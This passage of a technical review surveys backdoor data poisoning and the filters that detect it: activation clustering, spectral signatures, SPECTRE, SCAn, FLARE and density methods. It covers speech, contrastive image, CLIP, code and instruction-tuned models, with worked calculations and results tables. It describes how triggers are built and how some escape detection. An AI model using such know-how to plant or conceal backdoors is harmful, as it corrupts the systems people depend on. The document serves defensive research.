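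Clean and poisoned samples may also differ in how much noise they have. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, the triggered samples varied visibly less than the clean classes, though the paper didn't measure how much this affected its theory. At a poisoned fraction of 7.5%, less noise among the poisoned samples would hardly change the variance of the whole class, but it could matter more to a filter that looks for unusually dense groups.

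The calculation uses exact variances, but a defender has to estimate them from a small sample, where chance makes some directions seem more variable than they are. With 1,024 dimensions and about 1,400 recordings, the largest noise variance would appear to be roughly 3.5 instead of 1. The poison in the example would still exceed that, but a weaker trigger might not.

The attack on the speaker's sex violates two of the assumptions. In that attack, sex divides the clean samples from the poisoned ones, so it is not a competing attribute. If the shifts were perpendicular, sex would add to the poison's gap, which would grow from 8.94 to 10.8 with the example's numbers. K-means should then find the poison more easily, but it didn't in the actual test.

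One possible explanation, suggested earlier, is that training moved triggered male voices towards female ones. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* found a similar movement towards the target class in images. The trigger's shift would then oppose the attribute's shift, and the poisoned recordings could end up close to the clean ones. Another attribute the model learned, such as age, could then outweigh the remaining gap between them.

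## Do other general-purpose embeddings show the same overlap?

Poisoned and clean samples also overlap in some other general-purpose embeddings, but they separate clearly in others. These embeddings come from encoders trained on unlabelled images, captions or large collections of program code, whereas the speech encoder was trained on several labelled tasks. The studies below show that overlap can arise without multitask training. They can't show that multitask training causes overlap, because none of them trained the same encoder once on a single labelled task and once on several.

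### Contrastive image encoders

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and moves their embeddings together. Most versions also push the embeddings of different images apart. In SimCLR, a common version, the loss for two copies *x* and *x*⁺ of an image is

−log [ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)/τ) / ( exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻)/τ) ) ].

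Here *f* is the encoder, the sum runs over copies *x*⁻ of other images, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The user later trains a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled data.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared contrastive training with ordinary supervised training. They used the same images, type of network and triggers for both, and adjusted training length to keep clean accuracy similar. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training data. For two of the three triggers, all of the poison came from the target class and kept its correct label. On CIFAR-10, this means about 10% of the target class was poisoned, a proportion that activation clustering detected easily in 2018.

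The poisoned images formed a separate group in a two-dimensional plot after supervised training, but overlapped heavily with clean images of the target class after contrastive training. The plotted attack used correct labels in both cases, so mislabeling can't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues also measured the overlap. They built a pool with as many poisoned images as clean images from each class, then looked up which pool images were nearest to other clean images from the target class. With supervised training, poisoned images appeared among these neighbours about as often as images of an unrelated class. With MoCo, another contrastive method, about 31% of the neighbours on CIFAR-100 were poisoned and about the same share were clean images of the target class, compared with about 1% each if neighbours were random. The pattern was similar at earlier layers, so filtering at another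 layer probably wouldn't help much.

The filters gave mixed results. SCAn, the statistical test for whether a class contains two groups, was run on a test set of half triggered and half clean images. The table shows the share of triggered images it found when allowed to flag 2% of the clean ones.

| Trigger | Supervised encoder | SimCLR encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Change to certain image frequencies | 68.0% | 28.0% |
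| Small patch | 85.5% | 76.7% |

Contrastive training made the frequency trigger much harder to find but had a smaller effect on the patch, so detection depends on the attack as well as the embedding. The patch may also have been the less dangerous trigger. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, by the same group (Li, Pang and colleagues), reports that a patch in a fixed corner hardly worked against contrastive encoders. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 11%, where guessing would give 10%.

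Activation clustering identified the wrong class as the target on the SimCLR encoder, even though the researchers supplied the labels it needs, because the target class had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes. This tested the silhouette rule, the least reliable of the three 2018 decision rules, so it doesn't show whether k-means had isolated the poison. Both papers report this result, apparently from the same experiment, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

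### Why a contrastive backdoor needs some overlap

A supervised network can place poisoned samples in a separate group from clean samples of the target class, because its last layer can give both groups the same label. A contrastive encoder has no such layer, and the classifier added later may never be trained on triggered images. In that case, the attack works only if the encoder places triggered images in the region the classifier already assigns to the target class.

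Li and colleagues explain how training can do this with a simplified model. Suppose that the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture, (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*), of the image *x* and the trigger *r*. Contrastive training increases the dot product between two copies of this image, which expands to

(1 − α)² *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺) + α² *f*(*r*)·*f*(*r*⁺) + α(1 − α)[*f*(*x*)·*f*(*r*⁺) + *f*(*r*)·*f*(*x*⁺)].

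The first term aligns the image with its copy, and the second does the same for the trigger. The last term pulls the trigger towards the image's content, which belongs to the target class. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when image and trigger contribute equally but only 0.09 when either contributes 90%. A very weak or very strong trigger should therefore produce little overlap.

As the trigger grew stronger, the share of target-class images among a triggered image's neighbours rose from 0% to 100%, then fell back to 0%. Attack success rose and fell similarly, with a slight delay. In a supervised network, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed there.

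So the overlap in these encoders comes from the training method and the attack together. This explanation doesn't directly apply to the speech model, where false labels linked the trigger to the attacker's answer and the poisoned samples didn't have to resemble clean samples of the target class.

### Poison in unusually dense regions

Zhu, Jin and colleagues detected much of this poison in *DIFT*. They tested SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL (a contrastive method that doesn't push different images apart) at a 1% poisoning rate. Poisoned embeddings lay unusually close to one another, so the method measures each sample's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and selects the samples with the shortest distances.

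This is compatible with the finding that poisoned and clean images are mixed. Suppose that clean embeddings lie at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a line, and poisoned ones at 14, 15 and 16. The three nearest neighbours of the clean points at 10 and 20 are all poisoned, so the groups seem mixed. K-means with two clusters puts all three poisoned points with three clean ones. But each poisoned point's second-nearest neighbour is at most 2 away, while each clean point's is at least 5 away, so a filter based on density would find all the poisoned points and no clean ones.

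Some clean images also lie in dense regions. To remove these false alarms, Zhu and colleagues used ten verified clean images per class and kept a dense sample as a suspect only if it was far from the clean images of every class. In an example with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this distance separated poisoned samples from false alarms well. The separation also suggests that the poisoned samples lay outside the target class, whereas Li and colleagues found them mixed in with it. Trigger strength may explain some of the difference, because Zhu and colleagues used a frequency change twice as strong as the original attack's default.

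Density-based clustering alone did not remove the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues used a standard version of it to delete samples and then retrained, attack success fell from 98–99% to 47–52% on CIFAR-10 and from about 96% to 63–75% on CIFAR-100.

Their full method reduced attack success to at most 2.5% on both datasets, but this figure overstates how well the poison could be filtered. After finding the suspected samples, the method trains the encoder to spread them apart, then continues training on the rest. Without the spreading step, attack success on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was 86.4%. (That version continued from an encoder that already had the backdoor, so it isn't a test of filtering followed by retraining from scratch.)

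### Poison as outliers in image-text models

CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pretraining, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. It brings each image's embedding close to that of its caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. The embeddings are general-purpose because captions can describe almost anything. A user can classify an image by checking whether its embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a banana" or that of another phrase.

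In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP models trained on about 2.3 million captioned web images. In most attacks, they added a trigger to an image and replaced its caption with one naming the target. With the ResNet-50 image encoder, a small patch on 0.01% of the images (about 230) gave an attack success rate of 100%.

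The method found poisoned images by their unusually large distance from their neighbours. It draws a random batch of 1,024 images and measures each image's distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch with one poisoned image has about a 90% chance of containing no others, in which case the poisoned image's neighbours are all clean and far away from it.

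For each encoder, the table gives the AUROC of this distance for five of the ten attacks. The AUROC is the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one. ViT-B-16 is an image encoder with a different design from ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: AUROC | ViT-B-16: attack success | ViT-B-16: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
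| Faint picture over the image | 75.9% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 99.8% | 12.2% | 98.5% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 98.5% | 36.2% | 78.3% |
| Patch with unchanged captions | 95.0% | 96.8% | 19.0% | 69.2% |

With ResNet-50, the AUROC was at least 96.8% in all ten attacks. ViT-B-16 was less consistent, though its two lowest results came from attacks that often failed. The type of encoder therefore affects how well poisoned samples separate from clean ones, even with the same data and a similar training method. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data, then training any other encoder on what remains.

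Filtering also worked as a defence. Huang and colleagues scored the images with a related method, which compares each image's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% and retrained. With ResNet-50, attack success fell below 1% for most triggers and was slightly higher for two. Deleting 1% was enough for the patch trigger. Even that removed about 100 images for every poisoned one, but the deletions had little effect on clean accuracy, partly because web data contain many useless images. Clean accuracy was only about 17% before filtering, so a better model might lose more accuracy.

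The highest-scoring images in the original data included nearly identical birthday cakes, which appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered from their model a pattern that worked as a trigger on 92% of test images. Nobody is known to have planted it, which supports Khaddaj and colleagues' point that a trigger doesn't have to be malicious.

Huang and colleagues call the neighbourhoods of poisoned samples sparse, but also describe the samples as tightly clustered and far from clean data. Zhu and colleagues call the neighbourhoods dense. Much of this difference may come from how the two methods choose neighbours. If 500 poisoned images form a tight group in a training set of 50,000, a search through the whole set finds hundreds of close neighbours for each one, so the region looks dense. A random batch of 1,024 contains about ten of them, so a poisoned image's 16th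 nearest neighbour is a distant clean image and the region looks sparse.

Their results also show the reverse effect, with the distances for poisoned images falling sharply as the poisoning rate rises. At about 1.6%, a batch contains more than 16 poisoned images on average. Huang and colleagues report that detection still worked at rates of up to 10%, but at that rate the method would presumably need to use a more distant neighbour than the 16th.

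These experiments don't show whether activation clustering or spectral signatures would fail on CLIP. Both filters examine one class at a time, and CLIP's training data have no classes. The comparison used other detectors, such as one that looks for samples with unusually low training loss.

### Code models and the choice of singular vectors

Code models are trained on large collections of programs, then fine-tuned for tasks such as describing what a function does. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the spectral-signature filter to code in 2022 and got better results with ten or more directions than with one. Later studies have often used ten directions.

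The worked example in the previous section suggests why this helps. Poison produced only the second-largest variance, so a filter using the first direction alone did no better than chance. Adding up the squared distances along the first two directions gives an average score of about 11 for clean samples and 79 for poisoned ones. More directions can therefore reveal poison that the first one misses, but each also adds variation from clean samples to the score.

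*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested 28 versions of the filter on summarising Python functions. It varied the number of singular vectors, the model that produced the embeddings (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data deleted (10% or 15%). The three attacks, each run at three poisoning rates, inserted fixed code, varied code or changes adapted to each function. Each attack made the summarising model output the claim that the function loads safely from disk. Before filtering, all nine combinations of attack and poisoning rate succeeded every time.

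The table shows average attack success after filtering and retraining, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Poisoning rate | 1–3 singular vectors | 10–50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, using more vectors made a large difference. Rare poison adds little variance, so its direction should rank lower, and a filter has to examine more directions to reach it. At higher rates, the differences are small and the intervals overlap widely, though the study recommends using three vectors or fewer.

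The share of data deleted also affects this comparison. When 1% of the samples are poisoned, deleting 10–15% of the data removes 10 to 15 times as many samples as were poisoned, but when 10% are poisoned, it removes only 1 to 1.5 times as many. At the higher rate, even a few ranking errors leave poisoned samples in the data, whichever directions the filter uses.

Individual settings could do much better than the averages. With varied code at a 5% poisoning rate, the usual setting of ten vectors left attack success at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4.3%. With fixed code, the usual setting left it at 98.2% and the best reduced it to 28.1%. In four of the nine attacks, the usual setting already reduced attack success to zero. The researchers compared settings by measuring how often the known attack still worked, which a defender couldn't do.

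When 5% of the data was poisoned, the best settings that deleted 15% of the data left training sets that were 99.67–99.83% clean. They removed roughly 94–97% of the poison, so most of it was separable. The number of poisoned samples left did not determine how well the backdoor survived. After retraining, the adaptive attack never succeeded even though it left the most poison, while the fixed attack left the least and still succeeded 28% of the time.

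The embedding model also affected which poisoned functions the filter missed. Against the adaptive attack, the filter tended to miss longer ones when it used CodeBERT's embeddings and shorter ones when it used CodeT5's. At a 1% poisoning rate, for example, the poisoned functions it missed with CodeBERT averaged 114 tokens, compared with 92 for those it found. With CodeT5, the missed functions averaged 74 tokens, compared with 102 for those it found. Ordinary properties such as length can therefore interfere with the score, much as the speaker's sex did in the speech model. The code models were fine-tuned on only one task, so this interference doesn't require fine-tuning on several.

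Attackers can also design code triggers to be hard to find. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a backdoor as a hidden mark of ownership. They split the trigger into single characters, replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and scatter the characters through the sample. They report low detection rates for spectral signatures, but they designed the method to escape detection, so the result is better evidence about the attack than about code embeddings in general.

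### Instruction-tuned language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks, such as translation, summarisation and question answering, which makes instruction-tuned models an obvious place to look for the overlap found in speech. None of the studies discussed here ran a clustering or spectral filter on the hidden states of such a model, so their results do not show whether the overlap occurs there.

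The closest test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers again trained and tested it only on summarising code. They poisoned 1% of the data and compared 10 singular vectors with 50.

| Trigger | Clean share of retained data: 10 vectors, 50 vectors | Attack success: 10 vectors, 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99.956%, 99.956% | 25%, 12.5% |
| Varied code | 99.957%, 99.957% | 100%, 50% |
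| Fixed code | 99.908%, 99.918% | 100%, 100% |

At most 0.1% of the retained data was poisoned in any run, so the filter removed at least 90% of the poison every time. The backdoor still often survived. The extra vectors hardly changed what remained in the data, so the lower success rates in the first two rows may be due to chance. All the success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests the researchers tested very few triggered inputs.

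The effect of many tasks is hard to predict, but many equally distinct tasks could hide poison less well than two. Suppose that a model learns *T* equally common tasks, and the average embeddings of any two are a distance *d* apart. The tasks then add a variance of *d*²/(2*T*) in any one direction among them, by the formula used earlier for spoken sentences. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, the poison must shift embeddings by about 5*d* to produce the leading direction when there are two tasks, but by only about *d* when there are 50.

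Real tasks are unlikely to be equally distinct. Requests for code may differ from requests for prose far more than two kinds of prose request differ from each other. If so, a few broad divisions could account for most of the variance, and poisoned samples would again be hard to find with one direction or two clusters. Anyone testing this would also need to decide which samples to compare, since free-text answers have no classes, and which token's hidden state should represent each sample.

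## Can clustering filters be repaired for multitask embeddings?

In the worked example, a second attribute hid the poison from both 2018 filters, although a boundary fitted with poisoned and clean labels still separated the two groups almost perfectly. A repaired filter would have to find such a boundary without those labels. It could use more clusters, remove the variation that the other tasks' labels explain, rescale the embedding, or combine several layers. Fortier and colleagues tried extra clusters on their speech model. Rescaling and combining layers have worked well on image classifiers, but none of the studies discussed here tested either on a multitask embedding.

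### More clusters

Fortier and colleagues chose four clusters by checking where the poisoned recordings fell. A defender can't do that, but could add clusters one at a time and see how much each improves the fit. In the worked example, the second cluster reduces the average squared distance by 9, the third by another 4.9, and the fourth by only 0.7. The defender would stop at three, the correct number.

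This method counts groups without showing what they are. If 7.5% of the speakers in a class with no poison had an unusual accent that moved their embeddings as far as the trigger does, the reductions would be the same. Real classes also divide less neatly. Two of the four clusters in the "angry" class followed the speaker's sex, while the others contained men and women in about equal numbers. Recordings of one sentence, "It's eleven o'clock", made up most of one cluster, and 72 actors in the class had read it. A defender who guessed that a trigger would affect both sexes alike would still have had to choose between two clusters.

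Fortier and colleagues warn that the size and silhouette rules for choosing a suspicious cluster become unstable as the number of clusters grows. At most two clusters can each hold more than 35% of a class, the limit used by Tamang and by Qi and colleagues, so with four clusters the size rule flags at least two in every clean class. Lowering the limit doesn't help if the poisoned cluster is large. In the emotion attack, a cluster containing all of the poison and no clean samples would hold about 27% of the class, slightly more than the 25% average for four clusters.

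A clean multitask class can have well-separated clusters, which the silhouette rule treats as a sign of poison. In the worked example with 20 dimensions and no poison, splitting the class into men and women gives a silhouette score of about 0.28. That is well above the thresholds Chen and colleagues suggested, so their rule would flag this clean class. The score also applies to the whole grouping, so with more than two clusters it doesn't show which one to delete.

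Retraining without a suspected cluster was the most reliable rule in 2018, but it depends on all the poison being in that cluster. With four clusters, k-means splits the poison in the worked example into men and women. If the defender leaves out the poisoned men, the new network can still learn the trigger from the poisoned women and give the men the attacker's label. The rule would then classify the men as clean. The same happens when the defender leaves out the women, so both poisoned clusters could pass.

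The rule can also flag a clean cluster as poisoned. A network trained without a cluster of angry women would learn anger mostly from men and might misclassify many of the women, which would make the cluster look poisoned. The rule also requires more computation, since checking four clusters in each of six emotion classes takes 24 training runs.

### Outputs that are sentences or numbers

Transcription and age prediction have no fixed classes to divide into clusters, and Fortier and colleagues relied on knowing the attack to build substitute classes. A defender without that knowledge would have to examine every plausible age range or group of sentences.

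A narrow age group can make the poison easier to find. If 30% of the speakers are spread evenly across ages 18 to 32, each age accounts for 2% of the recordings. Poisoning at a 7.5% rate relabels about 7.35% of all recordings as 25. That label grows to 9.35% of the dataset, while 24 and 26 each shrink to 1.85%, so counting the labels would reveal the target. About 79% of the recordings labelled 25 are then poisoned, compared with 21% of all those labelled 18 to 32.

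The attacker could avoid this by spreading the false ages over several years, or by replacing one false sentence with many that have similar meanings. The defender could respond by grouping similar outputs, for example by clustering the transcripts, but would again have to choose the right number of groups.

Another option is to ignore the outputs and cluster the whole dataset, but this reduces the poison's share of the samples. In the emotion attack, it falls from about 27% of the target class to about 6% of all recordings. By the earlier calculation, the gap between poisoned and clean samples would then have to be about 2.1 times the gap between men and women to dominate, up from 1.1 times. It would also have to outweigh the differences between the six emotions.

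### Using the other tasks' labels

Multitask data include labels that single-task data lack. Each emotion recording is also labelled with the speaker's sex and the words spoken, so a defender could divide the "angry" recordings by sex and run the filter on men and women separately. None of the studies discussed here tested this, so the argument for it rests on the worked example.

Among the men alone, the attribute that separated men from women no longer varies. The variance is 6.55 along the poison's direction and 1 in every other direction, so both 2018 filters should be able to find the poison again.

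Dividing a class by several attributes leaves very small groups. Given the dataset's size and the 80% share that Fortier and colleagues kept for training, the "angry" class should contain about 1,360 recordings, including the poisoned ones. Dividing them by sex and sentence gives 24 groups of about 57 recordings, with 15 or 16 poisoned recordings in each. Groups this small provide very little data for estimating directions in an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

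Subtraction uses the data more efficiently. The defender calculates how much each sex and each sentence shifts the average embedding, then subtracts the matching shifts from each recording's embedding. Each sentence's shift is estimated from more than 100 recordings. The method assumes that a given sentence shifts men's and women's embeddings in the same way. It preserves the gap between clean and poisoned recordings with the same sex and sentence labels, because it subtracts the same vector from both.

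The labels needn't be perfect. If the defender used a model's predictions and 2% of the speakers ended up in the wrong group, the variance along the attribute's direction in the worked example would rise from 1 to about 1.7, still far below the poison's 6.55. An attacker could falsify the other labels too, but that might make the poison easier to detect. A poisoned man labelled as a woman would differ from the clean women in both sex and trigger, and his embedding would be 10.8 units from their average instead of 8.94.

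The main weakness is that labels cover only some of the differences between recordings. Subtracting sex and sentence leaves the speaker's accent, the microphone and the background noise, any of which might vary more than the poison. The method also helps little when the attacker targets the speaker's sex. Everyone in the targeted class has the label "female", so subtracting sex removes no differences within it, and the celebrity recordings have only age left to subtract.

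### Whitening and the clean covariance

Whitening could also deal with unlabelled attributes. It multiplies each centred embedding by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean samples, so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the worked example, this divides each embedding's component along the attribute's direction by √10 and leaves its component along the poison's direction unchanged.

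The table compares the original embedding with two kinds of whitening. The last column uses the covariance of the whole class, including the poison.

| | Original | Whitened with clean covariance | Whitened with whole-class covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the attribute's direction | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance along the poison's direction | 6.55 | 6.55 | 1 |
| Direction of greatest variance | attribute | poison | none |
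| Reduction in squared distance from splitting by attribute | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reduction from isolating the poison | 5.55 | 5.55 | 0.85 |

After whitening with the clean covariance, the direction of greatest variance reveals the poison, and k-means does better by isolating the poison than by separating men from women. Whitening also lowers the gap required by the lemma of Tran and colleagues from about 28 to 8.94, so the poison meets their condition again.

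Whitening with the whole-class covariance removes the poison's extra variance along with the attribute's. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same point with a simplified model, arguing that principal component analysis is equally likely to pick any direction after this kind of whitening. Without whitening, filtering can increase the share of poison, because the poisoned samples lie near the centre along the chosen direction, so the filter deletes clean ones instead.

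A defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so they have to estimate the clean samples' covariance. SPECTRE and SCAn, which the image tests above compared with the 2018 filters, do this in different ways.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, developed by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned class itself. It first reduces the dimension of the embeddings with the same kind of analysis that the spectral filter uses. This is necessary because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and the main network had 4,096-dimensional embeddings but only 5,000 clean images per class.

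The next step uses robust statistics, methods designed to give accurate estimates even when some data are corrupt. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simple algorithm for estimating an average. It finds the direction of greatest variance, discards samples that lie unusually far out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. SPECTRE uses a related method that also estimates the covariance. Its guarantee assumes that the clean samples follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions.

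After whitening the class with these estimates, SPECTRE gives each sample an outlier score. If *h* is a whitened embedding and *S* is the covariance matrix of all the whitened samples, the score is

*h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(α(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1)).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, ‖*S*‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries. *Q* gives more weight to directions in which the whitened samples still vary a lot. With α = 0, all directions count equally, and with a very large α, only the one with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the worked example gives the poison's direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and every other direction a weight of 1.

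The intermediate value matters when poison occupies several directions. In one test, each poisoned image contained one of two trigger pixels. Of 250 poisoned images, 69 remained after filtering when all directions counted equally, 97 when only the top one counted, and 30 with the intermediate value, α = 4. Like the original spectral filter, SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times as many samples as the defender believes the attacker poisoned.

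Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE without whitening and with the ordinary covariance instead of the robust one. The table shows how many poisoned CIFAR-10 images each version removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One of three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
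| One of two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| One of two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Robust whitening made the most difference when there was little poison. Ordinary whitening often helped, which is consistent with the worked example. Even when no direction stands out, a poisoned sample can lie farther from the average than most clean ones, and a score that counts every direction can detect this.

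SPECTRE's performance depends heavily on how many dimensions it uses. With 500 images from one clean-label attack, it had to use no more than 55, because clean samples behaved too irregularly in the other dimensions. With 31 images from an attack using two pixels, it had to use at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the filter with many different numbers of dimensions, whiten the data using the samples left after each deletion, and choose the number that gives the highest average outlier score. Across their attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and never less than 87.1%. Always using 20 dimensions removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

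They use the same score to choose which class to filter, and it identified the correct class in all of their attacks that had a success rate above 33%. Choosing the wrong class may explain SPECTRE's failures in the earlier traffic-sign tests, but SPECTRE has also failed when given the target class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) gave SPECTRE that class and tested it on dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. Against one attack, SPECTRE detected poison on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but could not separate it from clean data on CIFAR-10.

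In a multitask embedding, an attribute shared by half of the class can easily lead k-means to split the class by that attribute instead of by poison. The same attribute should do little harm to SPECTRE's robust estimate, because neither half looks like a small group of outliers. A rare attribute is more dangerous to SPECTRE. If 5% of the clean speakers have an unusual accent, the estimator may treat them as corrupt and leave them out of the clean covariance. Whitening would then make the accent stand out as it does the trigger, and SPECTRE could use up its limited deletions on clean recordings.

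The emotion attack's estimated 27% poison rate helps k-means but makes the clean covariance harder to estimate. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, the number of poisoned images never exceeded 10% of the number of clean images in the target class.

### SCAn

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this difficulty by using a small set of verified clean samples to learn how clean embeddings vary within a class. Its method, SCAn, treats each embedding as the sum of an identity, shared by every sample in a class, and a variation. In face recognition, the identity would be the person and the variation would include pose and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, so it can learn one covariance matrix from all the clean samples together.

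For each class in the suspect data, SCAn then looks for two groups that differ in identity but share this variation. It first splits the samples at random and calculates each group's average. It then finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups with those averages and the known covariance, and reassigns each sample by which side of the boundary it falls on. It recalculates the averages and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

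Two groups always fit better than one, so SCAn measures how much better. With μ as the average of the whole class, μ_j as the average of a sample's own group and Σ as the shared covariance, it calculates

*J* = sum over samples *r* of [(*r* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*r* − μ) − (*r* − μ_j)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*r* − μ_j)].

This is the total reduction in squared distance after whitening, so the procedure is close to k-means with two clusters on a whitened embedding. For 1,000 recordings from the worked example, isolating the poison gives a *J* of about 5,550, while the best split of a clean class, into men and women, gives about 900. SCAn flags a class if its *J* differs from the median by more than about 11 times the typical difference. Splitting by sex would improve the fit in every class, so it wouldn't make any one class look unusual.

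Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors. When they set each method to catch 99% of the poisoned classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes and activation clustering flagged 90.6%. On 320 CIFAR-10 models, the figures were 0% and 47.8%. Against ordinary triggers, neither method raised false alarms on either dataset.

In one test, a clean set of verified images equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough for SCAn. In another, SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the "clean" set were poisoned. But with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight triggers with different targets.

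Tang and colleagues report that SCAn detected an attack that, like Blend, overlays a faint picture on images. But SCAn removed none of the Blend poison in Qi and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, perhaps because the target class contained so few poisoned samples.

SCAn's assumptions suit the emotion task fairly well. The same actors read the same sentences in every emotion, so differences in sex and wording should be similar across the six classes. But anger may change some voices more than others, so a clean set would need enough speakers to capture that variation.

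SCAn's usual test can't work for the speaker's sex, because there are only two classes. The median of two scores lies halfway between them, so both differ from it by the same amount. The test statistic is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however much poison there is, and never reaches the threshold of 7.39. A defender would need a different comparison, such as the score of a verified clean sample of the same class. Transcription and age would need substitute classes before SCAn could be applied. Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on image classification.

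### Combining several layers

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) question relying on a single layer. They found that poisoned and clean images sometimes separated in the early or middle layers but not in the later ones, and that the best layer depended on the attack. This could matter for the speech model, because Fortier and colleagues examined only its encoder's output.

FLARE works with image networks in which each layer produces many feature maps, grids showing where in the image a feature appears. It measures how unusual each value in a map is, using the average and variance the network stored for that map. It then takes the most unusual value from each map and joins these values from all the hidden layers into one long vector.

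FLARE then shortens this vector and clusters the whole dataset by density, without using the labels or a preset number of clusters. As the required density rises, loose groups break apart and tight ones remain. FLARE divides the dataset into two main clusters and treats the one that persists over the wider range of densities as poison. The reasoning is that poisoned samples share a trigger and should form a compact group, while clean samples vary more.

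The last layers separate the classes, so clean images form several compact groups. FLARE therefore drops layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger of its two clusters stays together over a wide enough range of densities. In one test, this step reduced the share of clean images deleted from 20.15% to zero.

Hou and colleagues ran 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. FLARE removed at least 97.9% of the poison in 20 of them and never more than 0.3% of the clean images. The two weaker results, 95.8% and 80.5%, came from WaNet, which slightly warps each image. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, FLARE removed at least 93.7% of the poison in ten attacks. It also removed 92.1% of the poison from an attack designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean samples.

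The comparison with activation clustering was most striking for attacks without a single target class. In some, the attacker relabelled each poisoned image as the next class, and in others the false labels were random. Activation clustering removed less than 1% of the poison in all 14 of these CIFAR-10 attacks, while deleting about 10% of the clean images. Chen and colleagues had also relabelled each poisoned digit as the next one, yet activation clustering found almost all of the poison. The difference in results may come from the images or the networks.

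FLARE doesn't need classes, so it could suit speech tasks such as transcription and age prediction. Keeping the most unusual value could also preserve the effect of a short click, which averaging over the whole recording would weaken.

The early layers might also help a filter find poisoned samples. Fortier and colleagues froze the first nine layers of their main encoder during training, so the poison could not change how those layers represent sound. These layers may still represent the click because it is audible. A filter that used them would detect an unusual sound, whether or not the model had learned a backdoor from it, so it might also delete clean recordings with harmless clicks.

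But the division between male and female voices could mislead FLARE as it did k-means. Pitch is a basic property, so early layers probably represent it, and dropping later layers may not remove it. If the two main clusters separated men from women, FLARE would label one as poison and delete about half the data. Something similar happened in the image tests when Hou and colleagues raised the threshold for dropping layers from 0.02 to 0.05. FLARE still found all the poison, but it also deleted 33.9% of the clean images in one attack and 40.7% in another.

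A speech version would also need a different way to measure unusual values. WavLM, the main speech encoder, is a transformer, and transformers don't normally store the averages and variances that FLARE uses. The defender could calculate them from the suspect data, but the poison would affect them slightly. Hou and colleagues leave speech and text to future work.

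## Which defences do not need poisoned samples to form a cluster?

Some defences do not assume that poisoned samples form a separate group in the embedding, though each makes another assumption. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares the suspect data with a small trusted set. Khaddaj and colleagues look for the training samples with the strongest effect on a model's output. Telltale, a filter from *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tracks each sample's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) from one pass through the data to the next. Fortier and colleagues left the data unchanged and retrained parts of the poisoned speech model.

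| Defence | Assumption | Trusted data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
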